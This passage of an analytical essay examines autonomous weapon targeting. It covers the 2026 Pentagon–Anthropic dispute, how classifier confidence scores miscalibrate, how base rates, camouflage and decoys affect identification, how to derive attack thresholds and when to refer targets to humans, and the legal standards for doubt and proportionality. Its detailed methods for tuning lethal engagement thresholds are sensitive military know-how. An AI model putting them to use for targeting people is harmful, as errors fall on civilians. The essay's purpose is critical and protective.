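The Senate committee voted 18 to 9 to send its bill to the full Senate. Kelly voted against it, citing its $1.15 trillion cost and a lack of transparency, since the president had gone to war with Iran in defiance of Congress. In late October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026). On 8 December both chambers released new versions of the bill that still differed, according to Aviation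 Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). Neither version was law at that point, so Kelly's amendment did not bind the Pentagon.

### What a commander cannot foresee

The main objection is that limits set at 4.30 can't reflect what happens at 5.20. Suppose the crew of a tank in the strip abandons it overnight, and in the morning a farmer hitches it to a tractor to clear the field. The drone may kill the farmer even though it has labelled the tank correctly, with a score of 99%.

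Supporters can reply that older weapons have the same problem. A cruise missile may fly for an hour, and the people who launched it don't know who will be standing at the target when it arrives. But they know where it will land and can study that spot. The commander of the drone has to judge that an attack would be acceptable anywhere in the strip. A commander might be able to make that judgement for a very large area of open sea, but in a town there may be no area small enough.

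Narrower areas and shorter times help a lot. Suppose a road through the strip carries 40 civilian vehicles an hour, and the software wrongly accepts one in 200 of them as a target. If each mistake is independent of the others, the chance that the software wrongly accepts at least one vehicle is about 10% in half an hour, when 20 vehicles pass, and about 87% over ten hours, when 400 pass. A short mission also means that the commander's information is fresher. The drawback of both limits is that the drone finds fewer real targets, especially if they move.

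A weapon restricted to attacking objects such as tanks and radars never has to classify a person as a fighter or a civilian. It can still kill a farmer whose tractor it misidentifies as a tank, or a crew trying to surrender.

Recalling the drone would save the farmer if somebody saw him and the link worked. Supporters want these weapons largely for places where the link doesn't work, so recall is their weakest reply. A timer is more dependable because the drone can stop attacking at 5.40 without receiving a signal, but for the forty minutes before that, only the limits protect the farmer.

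### The Anthropic dispute

All these limits also rely on the assumption that the software respects them and recognises targets well enough. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, quarrelled publicly over that assumption. Anthropic had a defence contract but refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 2026 called for contracts that allow "any lawful use".

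Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal in a statement on 26 February. He wrote that such weapons may prove critical for national defence, but objected that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to run them and that the necessary safeguards don't exist yet. He also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

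Earlier the same day, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had written in a public post that the department didn't want AI weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. On 27 February the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits.

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) calls this a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The evidence does not support so strong a claim, because a government can refuse to let a supplier decide how it fights and still test its weapons properly. But "lawful" is a weaker condition than it may sound, because the senior review and much of the testing come from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can revise, and partly waive, without a change in the law.

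The June memorandum gave the government more power over suppliers by requiring agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also requires reliability, which the White House defines as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". So both sides accept that a weapon's AI has to be reliable, but they disagree about who decides when it is. Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how its models fail, but less about the conditions in which the Pentagon would use them.

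Amodei gave no error rates and Parnell gave no test results, so their statements can't show who was right about the technology. Amodei's claim was about general-purpose models in early 2026, so it applies little to the Phalanx or to a small classifier trained only to find tanks. Better models could also make it out of date.

A test that could settle the question would have to measure the confidence scores a model gives its errors, as well as how often it is right. Suppose one model misidentifies a tenth of the vehicles it sees but gives low scores to nearly all of those it gets wrong, while another misidentifies only a twentieth but gives those errors scores of 99%. If a weapon attacked only when the score was above 95%, the less accurate model would cause fewer wrong attacks.

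## What a confidence score says and when it misleads

How a classifier produces its scores determines whether its errors get low or high ones. The last step in a typical classifier converts raw numbers called logits, one for each category, into percentages. Logits have no unit and no fixed range. Suppose the drone's network computes 3.08 for "vehicle, hostile", 0.81 for "vehicle, civilian" and 0 for "everything else". The softmax function raises e, about 2.72, to the power of each logit, which gives 21.8, 2.25 and 1. It then divides each result by their total, about 25, and the drone reports 87%, 9% and 4%.

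Softmax divides 100% among the classifier's categories even when the image shows a combine harvester unlike anything in the training images, and "hostile" may receive most of it.

Training can also push scores too high. The training program adjusts the network to reduce a penalty that grows as the probability the network gives the correct label falls. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains that a large network eventually labels almost all its training images correctly, and the program can then reduce the penalty further only by moving the scores closer to 100%. In one test, errors on new images fell from 29% to 27% during this phase, while the probabilities got worse. The researchers also found more overconfidence in deeper and wider networks, though they don't claim to have proved the cause.

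### Comparing scores with outcomes

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every score p, its labels with that score are right a fraction p of the time. Nobody can check every possible score separately, so testers sort the labels into bands and compare the average score in each band with the share of correct labels. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

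Here nₖ is the number of labels in band k, N is the total number of labels, and the sum runs over all bands. Suppose engineers test the drone on 200 vehicles whose identity they know:

| Score band | Labels | Average score | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 40 | 60% | 55% | 5 points | 1 point |
| 70–90% | 60 | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 3 points |
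| 90–100% | 100 | 96% | 84% | 12 points | 6 points |

The ECE is 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 percentage points. For a weapon that fires only when its confidence is above 90%, the 12-point gap in the top band matters more than the average.

*Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) warns that the accuracy figure for a single band can hide large differences within it. If half the labels in the top band were for tanks, the band could be 84% accurate overall with 98% of the tank labels right but only 70% of the others. A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful either. Where 60% of the vehicles are hostile, a program that labels every vehicle "hostile, 60%" has an ECE of zero but can't distinguish the hostile vehicles from the rest.

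The result also depends on what testers count as correct. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied infrared images from drones, in which a person may fill only 4 by 12 pixels. Testers usually accept a detection if the overlap between the software's box and the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. If the software's box is off by two pixels horizontally and one vertically, the overlap is only 30% of that area, so the detection counts as an error even though it still lies on the person. Of the detections that failed the overlap rule, 84% passed a rule based on distance. Training the detector to fit its scores to the overlap rule raised its calibration error from 6.9 to 7.6 points on the images where people stood out least. A rescue team may need only an approximate location, but a weapon aimed at one of two people standing close together needs a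 more precise one.

### Ambiguous images and unfamiliar objects

A score of 60% can have different causes. At long range in fog, a farm truck and an armoured car may produce the same few grey pixels, and no amount of extra training would help the system tell them apart. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty Aware Human-machine Collaboration in Camouflaged Object Detection* (2025) gives the example of an animal that blends into branches and foliage. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, for example when the image is sharp but the training data never included this kind of vehicle.

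The cause of the uncertainty determines what a referral can achieve. In fog, the drone can fly closer or wait. If the vehicle is unfamiliar, a second pass only produces a better picture of something the network can't identify, so someone who recognises the vehicle has to identify it. A softmax score doesn't distinguish between these causes. It may not even be low for an unfamiliar vehicle, in which case the score gives no reason to refer the decision.

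### What the standard remedies can do

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, the temperature, before softmax. Engineers choose the temperature that best fits the scores to labelled images outside the training set. With a temperature of 2, the drone's 87% for "hostile" drops to 65%, and "civilian" rises from 9% to 21%. The order of the labels stays the same, so the method doesn't correct any misidentification.

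Guo and colleagues assumed that the images used to choose the temperature come from the same distribution as those the network processes later. That assumption fails under distribution shift, when a system operates in conditions that differ from those in which engineers trained and tested it. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) compared several methods under shift using the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes. Nearly all the alternatives, apart from leaving the network unchanged, did better than temperature scaling.

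An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train separately, usually from different random starting points. The drone would average their scores and treat disagreement as a warning that the object may be unfamiliar. The main drawback, according to *Shifts 2.0* (2022), is the computing power and memory an ensemble needs, both of which are scarce on a small drone. Agreement can also mislead, because detectors with the same design and training data can make the same mistakes when conditions change, as Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*. In tests on satellite and aerial images with added cloud, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that both ensembles and temperature scaling left large calibration errors.

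Out-of-distribution detection is meant to flag objects unlike those in the training data. One common method measures how far the network's internal representation of an image, a list of numbers, lies from the average for each known class. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, tested this on radar images of ships. They left one type of ship out of the training data, then measured how often a ship of that type got a higher uncertainty score than a ship of a known type. Random scores would give 50%. When they left out tankers, the best distance score reached 88% on one dataset but only 49% on another. The ordinary softmax score reached at best 43% and 58% respectively. A detector that flags one unfamiliar vehicle may therefore fail to flag a different one.

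Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels that should contain the true one. Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025), in *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction*, describes the steps, which for the drone could go like this:

1. Engineers collect 99 labelled vehicles that the network has not trained on.
2. For each vehicle, they subtract the score of its true label from 1. A large result means that the network gave the truth little weight.
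3. They sort the 99 results and, for 90% coverage, take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.92.
4. From then on, the drone lists every label that scores at least 1 − 0.92, or 8%.

The vehicle beside the barn would get the set "hostile or civilian", because "civilian" scored 9%. A cautious rule would let the drone attack only when the set contains no label other than "hostile".

The method guarantees that at least 90% of the sets contain the true label, averaged over all vehicles and calibration samples. This holds even for a badly calibrated network, but only if the new vehicles come from the same distribution as the 99 calibration vehicles. The guarantee doesn't apply to each class separately. If 90 of every 100 vehicles are hostile, a drone that labels every vehicle hostile reaches 90% coverage and is wrong about every civilian vehicle. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) notes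 that actual coverage can differ noticeably from the target when the calibration sample is small. With 99 vehicles, coverage would fall between about 87% and 93% roughly two times in three.

### When targets are rare

Even a recogniser that performs exactly as it did in testing can be wrong about most of the vehicles it labels hostile. Suppose it has 95% sensitivity, meaning that it labels 95% of hostile vehicles "hostile", and 95% specificity, meaning that it correctly clears 95% of civilian ones. How often a "hostile" label is right then depends on the base rate, the share of vehicles that really are hostile. For 10,000 vehicles:

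| Base rate | Hostile vehicles labelled "hostile" | Civilian vehicles labelled "hostile" | "Hostile" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 2% | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |

At a base rate of 2%, 200 of 10,000 vehicles are hostile and the other 9,800 are civilian. The recogniser finds 190 of the 200 but also labels 490 civilian vehicles "hostile", so only 190 of its 680 "hostile" labels are right. For 95% of those labels to be right, it would have to mislabel only about one civilian vehicle in a thousand.

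The calculation is shorter in odds. A "hostile" label is 19 times as likely for a hostile vehicle as for a civilian one (95% divided by 5%), so it multiplies the odds that the vehicle is hostile by 19. When half the vehicles are hostile, the odds rise from 1:1 to 19:1, a probability of 95%. When 2% are hostile, they rise from 1:49 to 19:49, or about 28%.

Engineers can correct a calibrated score in the same way:

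corrected odds = odds from the score × (base-rate odds now ÷ base-rate odds in the test)

If half the vehicles in the test were hostile, the drone's 87% confidence score means odds of about 6.7 to 1 that a vehicle is hostile. Over farmland where 2% of vehicles are hostile, correcting for the lower share divides those odds by 49, which leaves a 12% chance that the vehicle is hostile.

This works only if nothing has changed except the proportions. Somebody also has to know the base rate, and as the table shows, the difference between 1% and 5% matters a great deal. A commander can raise the base rate by sending the drone where civilians rarely go, but the estimate is out of date once refugees start using the road.

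### Measurements outside the training conditions

Battlefields also change what the sensor records. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network to tell 40 types of civilian vehicle apart in radar images. It identified 96.8% correctly in the kinds of scene it had trained on and 22.8% in new ones. Much of its accuracy in familiar scenes seems to come from the ground around the vehicles. On a test that mixed scenes, a network shown only the surroundings, with the vehicle blanked out, picked the right type 63% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Hiding the surroundings raised accuracy in new scenes from 22.8% to 30.8%.

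A further experiment left ten of the 40 types out of the training images taken from one viewing angle. The network was then tested on those types at that angle, 45 degrees from the nearest angle at which it had been trained on them. It identified 9% of the images correctly and assigned about 90% to types that had been in its training images from that angle. Shaya concludes that gaps in a library of reference images lead to confident wrong names rather than an answer of "unknown". The experiment recorded the names the network gave but not their scores, so it is stronger evidence that the names were wrong than that the network was confident in them. Shaya suggests that the system refer an image to an analyst whenever the library has nothing close to its viewing angle. This should take little extra work because the aircraft's viewing angle is already available.

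Zang and colleagues examined the confidence scores of eight radar detectors. They trained the detectors on measurements of the sea and tested each one on 70 other data groups with different wave echoes. If the scores had stayed calibrated, one minus the average score would have matched the error rate. The two differed by 32 percentage points on average, with low-error and high-error conditions weighted equally. Their scores tended to stay high in the conditions where the detectors made the most errors.

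An alternative estimate reduced the miss to about 2 points. It compares the overall mix of the detector's outputs with the mix of labels in the training data. Because it needs no new labels, it is a promising alarm for a deployed system. But a real change in the share of targets might also trigger it, and it can fail to detect errors that leave the overall mix unchanged.

Confidence scores can also mislead when a detector works from infrared images. In *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), one way of preparing the data roughly tripled the calibration error of a person detector without affecting its accuracy, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) reports that, in infrared, a detector for small drones gave roughly the same uncertainty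 for a drone's position whether it had located the drone well or badly.

Simple measures of image quality don't predict failure reliably either. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of software that detects people in aerial search-and-rescue images, added artificial smoke and dust that reduced contrast almost equally. One detector found 39% of the people in one of these conditions but only 6% in the other.

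Calibration doesn't always fail in bad conditions. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) found that rival methods for combining camera and radar images were overconfident in cloudy areas, while its own method stayed close to calibrated. But its developers had cloudy images to work with, and weapons developers can't collect images of a future battle. Many studies of target recognition still measure accuracy but not calibration. *SARATR-X-v2* (2026), which presents a large model for radar images, acknowledges that it addresses calibration only indirectly.

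### Camouflage and decoys

An enemy, unlike the weather, can deliberately exploit a detector's weak points. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, tested a detector of military vehicles that had trained only on uncamouflaged ones. Its mean average precision, a combined measure of how well it finds, identifies and locates objects, fell from 86.6 to 56.8 when the vehicles wore foliage, nets or special camouflage covers. Most were still clearly visible in these close-up photographs, and the detector mainly had trouble telling similar types apart. Adding artificial camouflage to some of the training images raised the score to 69.9, so developers can recover part of the loss if they know roughly what camouflage the enemy will use.

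Decoys lower the base rate of real targets. Suppose a classifier labels 100 objects "tank" and 90 of them are tanks. If the enemy then puts out 90 decoys that it also labels "tank", only 90 of the 190 labels are right, or 47%, even though the classifier hasn't changed. Hitting a decoy in an empty field mostly wastes a munition, but decoys can also draw fire towards nearby houses.

Disguising a target as something harmless may be harder. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tested whether printed patterns added to images of uncrewed boats could fool camera-based detectors. Patterns designed with full knowledge of the detector made it miss 18% to 23% of the boats it had found without them, but never made it report a harmless kind of vessel. The test used only 33 to 37 images per detector, so it is weak evidence about what a determined enemy could achieve.

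### Few confirmed outcomes, many copies

Armed forces could recalibrate a system in the field if they knew how often it was right. Zang and colleagues note that confirming what produced a radar echo usually takes manual checks, other sources or later analysis. Identifying a burnt-out vehicle behind enemy lines often takes the same work.

The problem is worse when few attacks have been confirmed. Suppose investigators confirm 20 attacks and find that the drone identified every target correctly. A drone that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of producing that record, and one that is right 90% of the time has a 12% chance. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, investigators would need about 300 confirmed attacks without a mistake. Even then, the record would not cover hostile vehicles that the drone had left alone, because nobody inspects those afterwards.

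Filling the gap by retraining a model on its own high-scoring labels can amplify false detections when those scores are badly calibrated, according to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection in new settings.

A related problem arises when people treat agreement between copies of one model as confirmation. Suppose two drones both label the same truck "hostile" in the earlier example, where 2% of vehicles are hostile. If their errors were independent, each label would multiply the odds that the truck is hostile by 19, raising the chance to 88%. If both drones run the same software and see the truck from the same side, the second label may add almost no information, leaving the chance near 28%.

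### From "armed man" to lawful target

Suppose the drone's camera picks out a person and the classifier returns "armed man, 95%", with perfect calibration. He may be a fighter, a herder guarding animals or a village policeman. If six in ten armed men in the district are fighters, and nothing else in the image helps tell them apart, the chance that this man is a fighter is 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%. Better calibration of the "armed man" score can't raise that figure, because the score doesn't measure whether an armed man is a fighter.

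Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides the legal duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding its legal significance and identifying the particular person or object. A calibrated score helps mainly with assessing reliability. Sari argues that the duty applies to the actual person or object the weapon selects, so an operator cannot fully meet it when activating the weapon. The ICRC suggests instead that the operator must complete verification before launch.

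*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* objects that critics hold autonomous weapons to a standard that the legal rule of distinction, which separates lawful targets from unlawful ones, does not set. Even if that is right, someone still has to decide whether an object or person with a given label is a lawful target. A commander can do most of this in advance for tanks, but to do it for armed men, the commander would need to know before launch that everyone with a weapon in the area will be a lawful target when the drone arrives.

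## How certain is certain enough to attack

A commander who trusts a probability still has to decide how high it must be before attacking, and that depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose p is the probability that the target is lawful, after any correction for poor calibration or a changed base rate. Attacking an unlawful target causes a loss W, and letting a lawful one go causes a loss M. For simplicity, assume the two correct decisions cause no loss.

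An attack is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × W. Holding fire is wrong with probability p, so its expected loss is p × M. Attacking is the better choice when

(1 − p) × W < p × M

which rearranges to

p > W / (W + M)

Only the ratio of W to M matters:

| Loss from a wrongful attack, compared with a missed target | Attack only if p is above |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
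| 5 times as bad | 83% |
| 20 times as bad | 95.2% |
| 100 times as bad | 99.0% |
| 1,000 times as bad | 99.9% |

Conversely, a threshold t implies that W is t / (1 − t) times M, so whoever set the farmland drone's threshold at 85% treated hitting a farmer's truck as about 5.7 times as bad as missing a hostile one, perhaps without realizing it. The ratio rises steeply near the top of the scale, from 19 at a 95% threshold to 99 at 99%.

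A threshold that sounds strict for one attack can still allow many wrong attacks over a campaign. If an army makes 1,000 attacks, each with a 95% chance of being right, about 50 will be wrong. With W at 20 and M at 1, those 50 attacks cause a loss of 1,000. Holding fire every time would have caused a loss of 950, so the two choices are almost equally bad by this measure. A commander who would much rather let 950 tanks go than hit 50 farm trucks should use a higher W.

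### Referral as a third option

The drone can also refer the case to a person. Suppose the reviewer is always right, and the reviewer's time and the delay count as a loss of 0.3, whatever p is. With W at 20 and M at 1, holding fire has an expected loss of p, which is less than 0.3 when p is below 30%. Attacking has an expected loss of 20 × (1 − p), which is less than 0.3 when p is above 98.5%. So the drone should hold fire below 30%, refer from 30% to 98.5%, and attack above that. The vehicle beside the barn, at 87%, goes to the reviewer.

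Real reviewers are slower and make mistakes. If a reviewer approves one in ten unlawful targets and rejects one in ten lawful ones, the expected loss from referring is

0.3 + 0.1 × 20 × (1 − p) + 0.1 × p

Comparing this with the losses from holding fire and attacking gives a narrower range for referral:

| Reviewer | Hold fire below | Refer | Attack above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong, cost 0.3 | 30% | 30% to 98.5% | 98.5% |
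| Never wrong but slower, cost 0.6 | 60% | 60% to 97% | 97% |
| Cost 0.3, approves 10% of unlawful targets, rejects 10% of lawful ones | 79% | 79% to 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Cost 0.3, approves 30% of unlawful targets, rejects 10% of lawful ones | 91% | 91% to 97.2% | 97.2% |

With the worst of these reviewers, the drone should leave the vehicle at 87% alone without referring it. It should also attack without approval at a slightly lower score than with a better reviewer, because referral achieves less. If the reviewer approved nearly 60% of the unlawful targets, referral would never be worthwhile, and the threshold would return to 95.2%.

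These figures assume that the reviewer is equally good at every score, which is optimistic if the reviewer sees only the drone's picture.

### When the probability itself is in doubt

The right decision can differ between two vehicles with the same p. Suppose p is 90% for both. One is in fog that won't lift, so another pass would give the drone no new information. The drone should hold fire on that vehicle, with an expected loss of 0.9.

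The other vehicle is a model missing from the training data, and a nearby patrol knows the local vehicles. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the patrol's answer will raise p to 99% and a 20% chance that it will lower p to 54%, which averages to the original 90%. The drone would attack at 99%, with an expected loss of 0.2, and hold fire at 54%, with an expected loss of 0.54. Asking the patrol therefore reduces the expected loss from 0.9 to about 0.27, before counting any loss from the delay. The answer is worth waiting for if the delay adds less than 0.63 to the expected loss.

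Lack of knowledge also makes p less trustworthy. Suppose a vehicle scores 97%. The engineers think there is an 80% chance that the scores are still accurate in this valley, and a 20% chance that conditions have changed so much that only 70% of vehicles with this score are lawful targets. The p to use is then 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 70%, or about 92%, which is too low for an attack.

In practice the engineers will rarely know the 80% or the 70% either. A commander can then require p to pass the threshold even on the worst plausible assumption, though this means missing more real targets. A good reason to accept this is that if conditions in the valley really have changed, 30 of every 100 attacks at that score will be wrong until somebody notices.

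### What the treaty says about doubt

The main treaty on the subject is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977. It binds 174 states, though not the United States. Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) sets a similar rule for objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as houses and schools. If in doubt, the attacker must presume that the enemy isn't using them for military action.

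Neither article specifies an amount of doubt. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, found from the drafting records that the delegates had left the question unsettled. The delegates rejected a Belgian and British proposal to presume a person was a civilian until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that he was about to commit a hostile act. Schmitt and Schauss conclude that an attack can be lawful despite some doubt, because any other reading would contradict how states have long fought. They also find general agreement that speculation is never enough to justify an attack.

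Britain's military manual gives a possible target the benefit of the doubt only in cases of "substantial doubt". It adds that this rule doesn't override a commander's duty to protect the troops, so M counts in the formula as well as W.

Article 52(3) fits the farmhouse better than the vehicle beside the barn. An attacker can recognize a house and may be unsure only how the enemy is using it, whereas the drone's uncertainty is about what the vehicle is. Schmitt and Schauss think it self-evident that doubt can also rule out attacks on other kinds of object.

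### The duty to check

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is lawful. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers a precaution feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay or lost targets. On this reading, Article 57 works much like the referral calculation.

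Wolf compares a system that is wrong about 20% of the targets it proposes with one that is wrong about 1%. A slower method that halves the errors would prevent 100 mistakes per 1,000 proposals in the first system but only 5 in the second. An army using the first system might therefore be required to accept the delay, while an army using the second might not.

Wolf considers choosing the threshold itself a precaution. Suppose 99% of the people or objects that completely match a target profile are lawful targets, but only half of all lawful targets match it completely. A weapon that also accepted partial matches would find more of the lawful targets, but it would also mistake more civilians for targets. The commander has to weigh the additional targets against the additional risk to civilians.

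Wolf also argues that the duty applies at every stage where an error can occur. Software may first classify a named man as a member of an armed group, and then identify a man in a certain building as him. If each result is 95% likely to be right and the errors are independent, the chance that both are right is about 90%. An operator who sees only one of the two figures would overestimate p.

Commanders partly control how long checking takes. If one reviewer must handle hundreds of proposals an hour, each referral becomes slow, and the commander could then cite the delay as a reason to skip it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) rejects that excuse, arguing that an armed force that deliberately shortens the time for verification is still responsible for the precautions it missed.

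Jamming is a harder case, because the enemy causes it. Without a link, the drone can't refer targets to a person, and the formula's threshold for attacking falls from 98.5% back to 95.2%. A vehicle scoring 97% would need a person's review before an attack while the link worked, but could be attacked without one once it failed. Blank (2025), in *The Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that losing technology doesn't diminish the duties of precaution and proportionality. That argument counts against treating a broken link as permission to attack on weaker evidence, though it doesn't require a check that has become impossible. A cautious commander could keep the threshold at 98.5% whether or not the link works.

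### The American dispute over presuming civilian status

In its 2015 *Law of War Manual*, the Pentagon denied that customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, contains any presumption that people or objects are civilian. Michael Schmitt and two other lawyers called this "clearly mistaken" in 2016. The law professor Adil Haque also wanted the manual changed, and wrote in *Misdirected* (2017) that it was misinforming American forces.

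In July 2023 the Pentagon reversed its position with new text under which commanders must presume that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. Under the same section, commanders may attack despite "some doubt" if they act in good faith on the information they have and take feasible precautions to verify the target.

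Some lawyers dislike the word "presumption". *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*, an essay on Articles of War, a law blog at the US military academy at West Point, cites a concern that a presumption would increase the risk to civilians and undermine respect for the law, presumably because fighters would gain more by posing as civilians. In *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (2023), on the same blog, Schmitt welcomed the change. He accepts that the word might make soldiers too cautious, but hopes that training will prevent this.

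The revision matters most when a commander knows nothing about a person, because the commander must then hold fire. It matters much less to an operator looking at "hostile, 87%", because the operator has information that points to a lawful target and the manual doesn't specify how strong that information must be.

### Reasonable certainty and near certainty

American rules of engagement in Iraq required "reasonable certainty" that a target was lawful, and Israel said it applied the same standard in Gaza in 2014. For counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones, the Obama administration's 2013 policy required "near certainty" that the target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. The first Trump administration reportedly lowered the first requirement to reasonable certainty and kept the second.

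Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* explains that the change concerned how certain an attacker had to be that a particular, already approved person was present, not the standard for deciding who is a lawful target. If everyone in a building is an enemy fighter, an attack on it may be lawful even if that person has left. A display that reads "target present, 95%" therefore means something different from one that reads "lawful target, 95%".

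Lawyers usually explain "reasonable" by imagining a sensible commander in the same position. In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable, on the information available, to believe that he is a combatant. The ICRC's guidance calls for as much certainty as an attacker can reasonably achieve in the circumstances. The circumstances it lists include the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm that a mistake would do to the attacker's forces or to protected people. The intelligence corresponds roughly to p, the urgency to the loss from waiting, and the harm to the losses M and W.

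The required level of certainty therefore depends on the circumstances. A general who has watched a house for three weeks and can strike on any day may need to be almost certain, while a sergeant under fire may need much less certainty. Lieutenant Colonel John Merriam, quoted by Just Security, draws the same contrast between senior headquarters and soldiers on the ground. A drone searching for parked vehicles is in a position closer to the general's, since it can usually circle again and no crew is at risk.

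### Can the standard be a number?

Schmitt opposes a single fixed threshold of certainty because he thinks an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable. He and Schauss express this as an inequality in which an attack is justified when the value of its intended effect, multiplied by the chance of achieving it, exceeds the value of the unintended harm, multiplied by the chance of causing it.

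They then break the chance of success into three parts:

- the chance that the attacker has identified the target correctly
- the chance that the weapon kills or destroys it
- how closely the death or damage is connected to the effect the attacker wants

If the last two parts make no difference, the inequality reduces to p > W / (W + M). Otherwise, the threshold changes. Suppose a commander's deputy is ready to take over, so that killing the commander is only half as likely to disrupt the enemy. That halves the expected benefit, and with W at 20 the threshold rises from 95.2% to 97.6%.

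Schmitt and Schauss insist that nobody should apply their formulas mechanically, because commanders can't measure these values precisely. They offer the formulas as a way to think about the decision, which they leave to the reasonable commander.

Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, objects to the balancing itself. Suppose a man may be about to set off a bomb that would kill ten people. If a commander counts every life equally, W is 1 and M is 10, so the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. The commander could then kill a man who is 91% likely to be a civilian. Haque argues that balancing leads to such results because it ignores a moral difference between killing people and letting them die. He holds that a soldier must at least reasonably believe that the target is a combatant, whatever is at stake.

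Above that minimum, the certainty Haque requires depends on the threat. Suppose a soldier sees three armed men. If they pose no immediate threat, he must be "reasonably convinced" that they are insurgents. If they seem about to attack a similar number of people, he need only be "reasonably confident". If they seem about to attack many more, reasonable belief is enough.

A percentage wouldn't fully capture this standard. As Schmitt and Schauss summarise it, Haque requires the evidence that someone is a lawful target to clearly outweigh the evidence against, and to be reliable enough to support any belief at all. A score of 90% based on one blurred frame might meet the first requirement but not the second. *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* says that analysts should give decision-makers the remaining uncertainties and possible alternative explanations along with their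 conclusions.

Others have proposed standards that are closer to numbers. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) replaces Haque's reasonable belief with a preponderance of the evidence, which in court usually means more likely than not. The military lawyer Geoffrey Corn borrows a series of standards from American law on police searches. Corn would require only reasonable suspicion to attack ordinary enemy troops and equipment, probable cause for objects that are normally civilian, a preponderance of the evidence for civilians who take part in the fighting, and something like clear and convincing proof for irregular fighters far from any battlefield. Definite standards like these are easier to teach than "reasonable", but two officers could still translate them into different percentages.

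Haque's objection to pure balancing is convincing because the formula sets no minimum level of certainty, so a large enough M can justify almost anything. Schmitt's own writing also supports a minimum. In 2016, he and his co-authors proposed text that would have presumed civilian status wherever "the preponderance of evidence points to civilian status", which would rule out the 9% threshold.

A weapon that engages automatically needs a number, but Schmitt is also right that one number can't cover both a tank in a desert and a man in a village. The armed force can choose a separate number for each type of target and each mission, and write down the reasons. A lawyer could then ask why the commander treated a wrongful attack as 5.7 times as bad as a missed one, which no one has to answer under a standard of "reasonable certainty". The number would be a commander's rule for one mission, and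 meeting it wouldn't prove that an attack was lawful.

### Why proportionality needs more than p

Even an attack on a correctly identified tank breaks the rule of proportionality if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

Let C be the expected harm to bystanders, which the attack causes whether or not the target is lawful. Attacking now costs (1 − p) × W + C, and the threshold becomes

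p > (W + C) / (W + M)

With W at 20, M at 1 and C at 0.5, the threshold rises from 95.2% to 97.6%. If C reached 1, the drone would need a p above 100%, so no score could justify the attack.

*Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Articles of War, 2025) describes an imaginary drone that recognises 99% of armoured vehicles but also mistakes one in ten school buses for one. If it met equal numbers of both, about 91% of the vehicles it identified as armoured would be. The author suggests three remedies, each of which changes a different term. Keeping the drone away from schools raises p, because it meets fewer buses. Flying at night leaves p unchanged but lowers W, because a parked bus is probably empty. Using a smaller warhead lowers C, even when the target really is an armoured vehicle.

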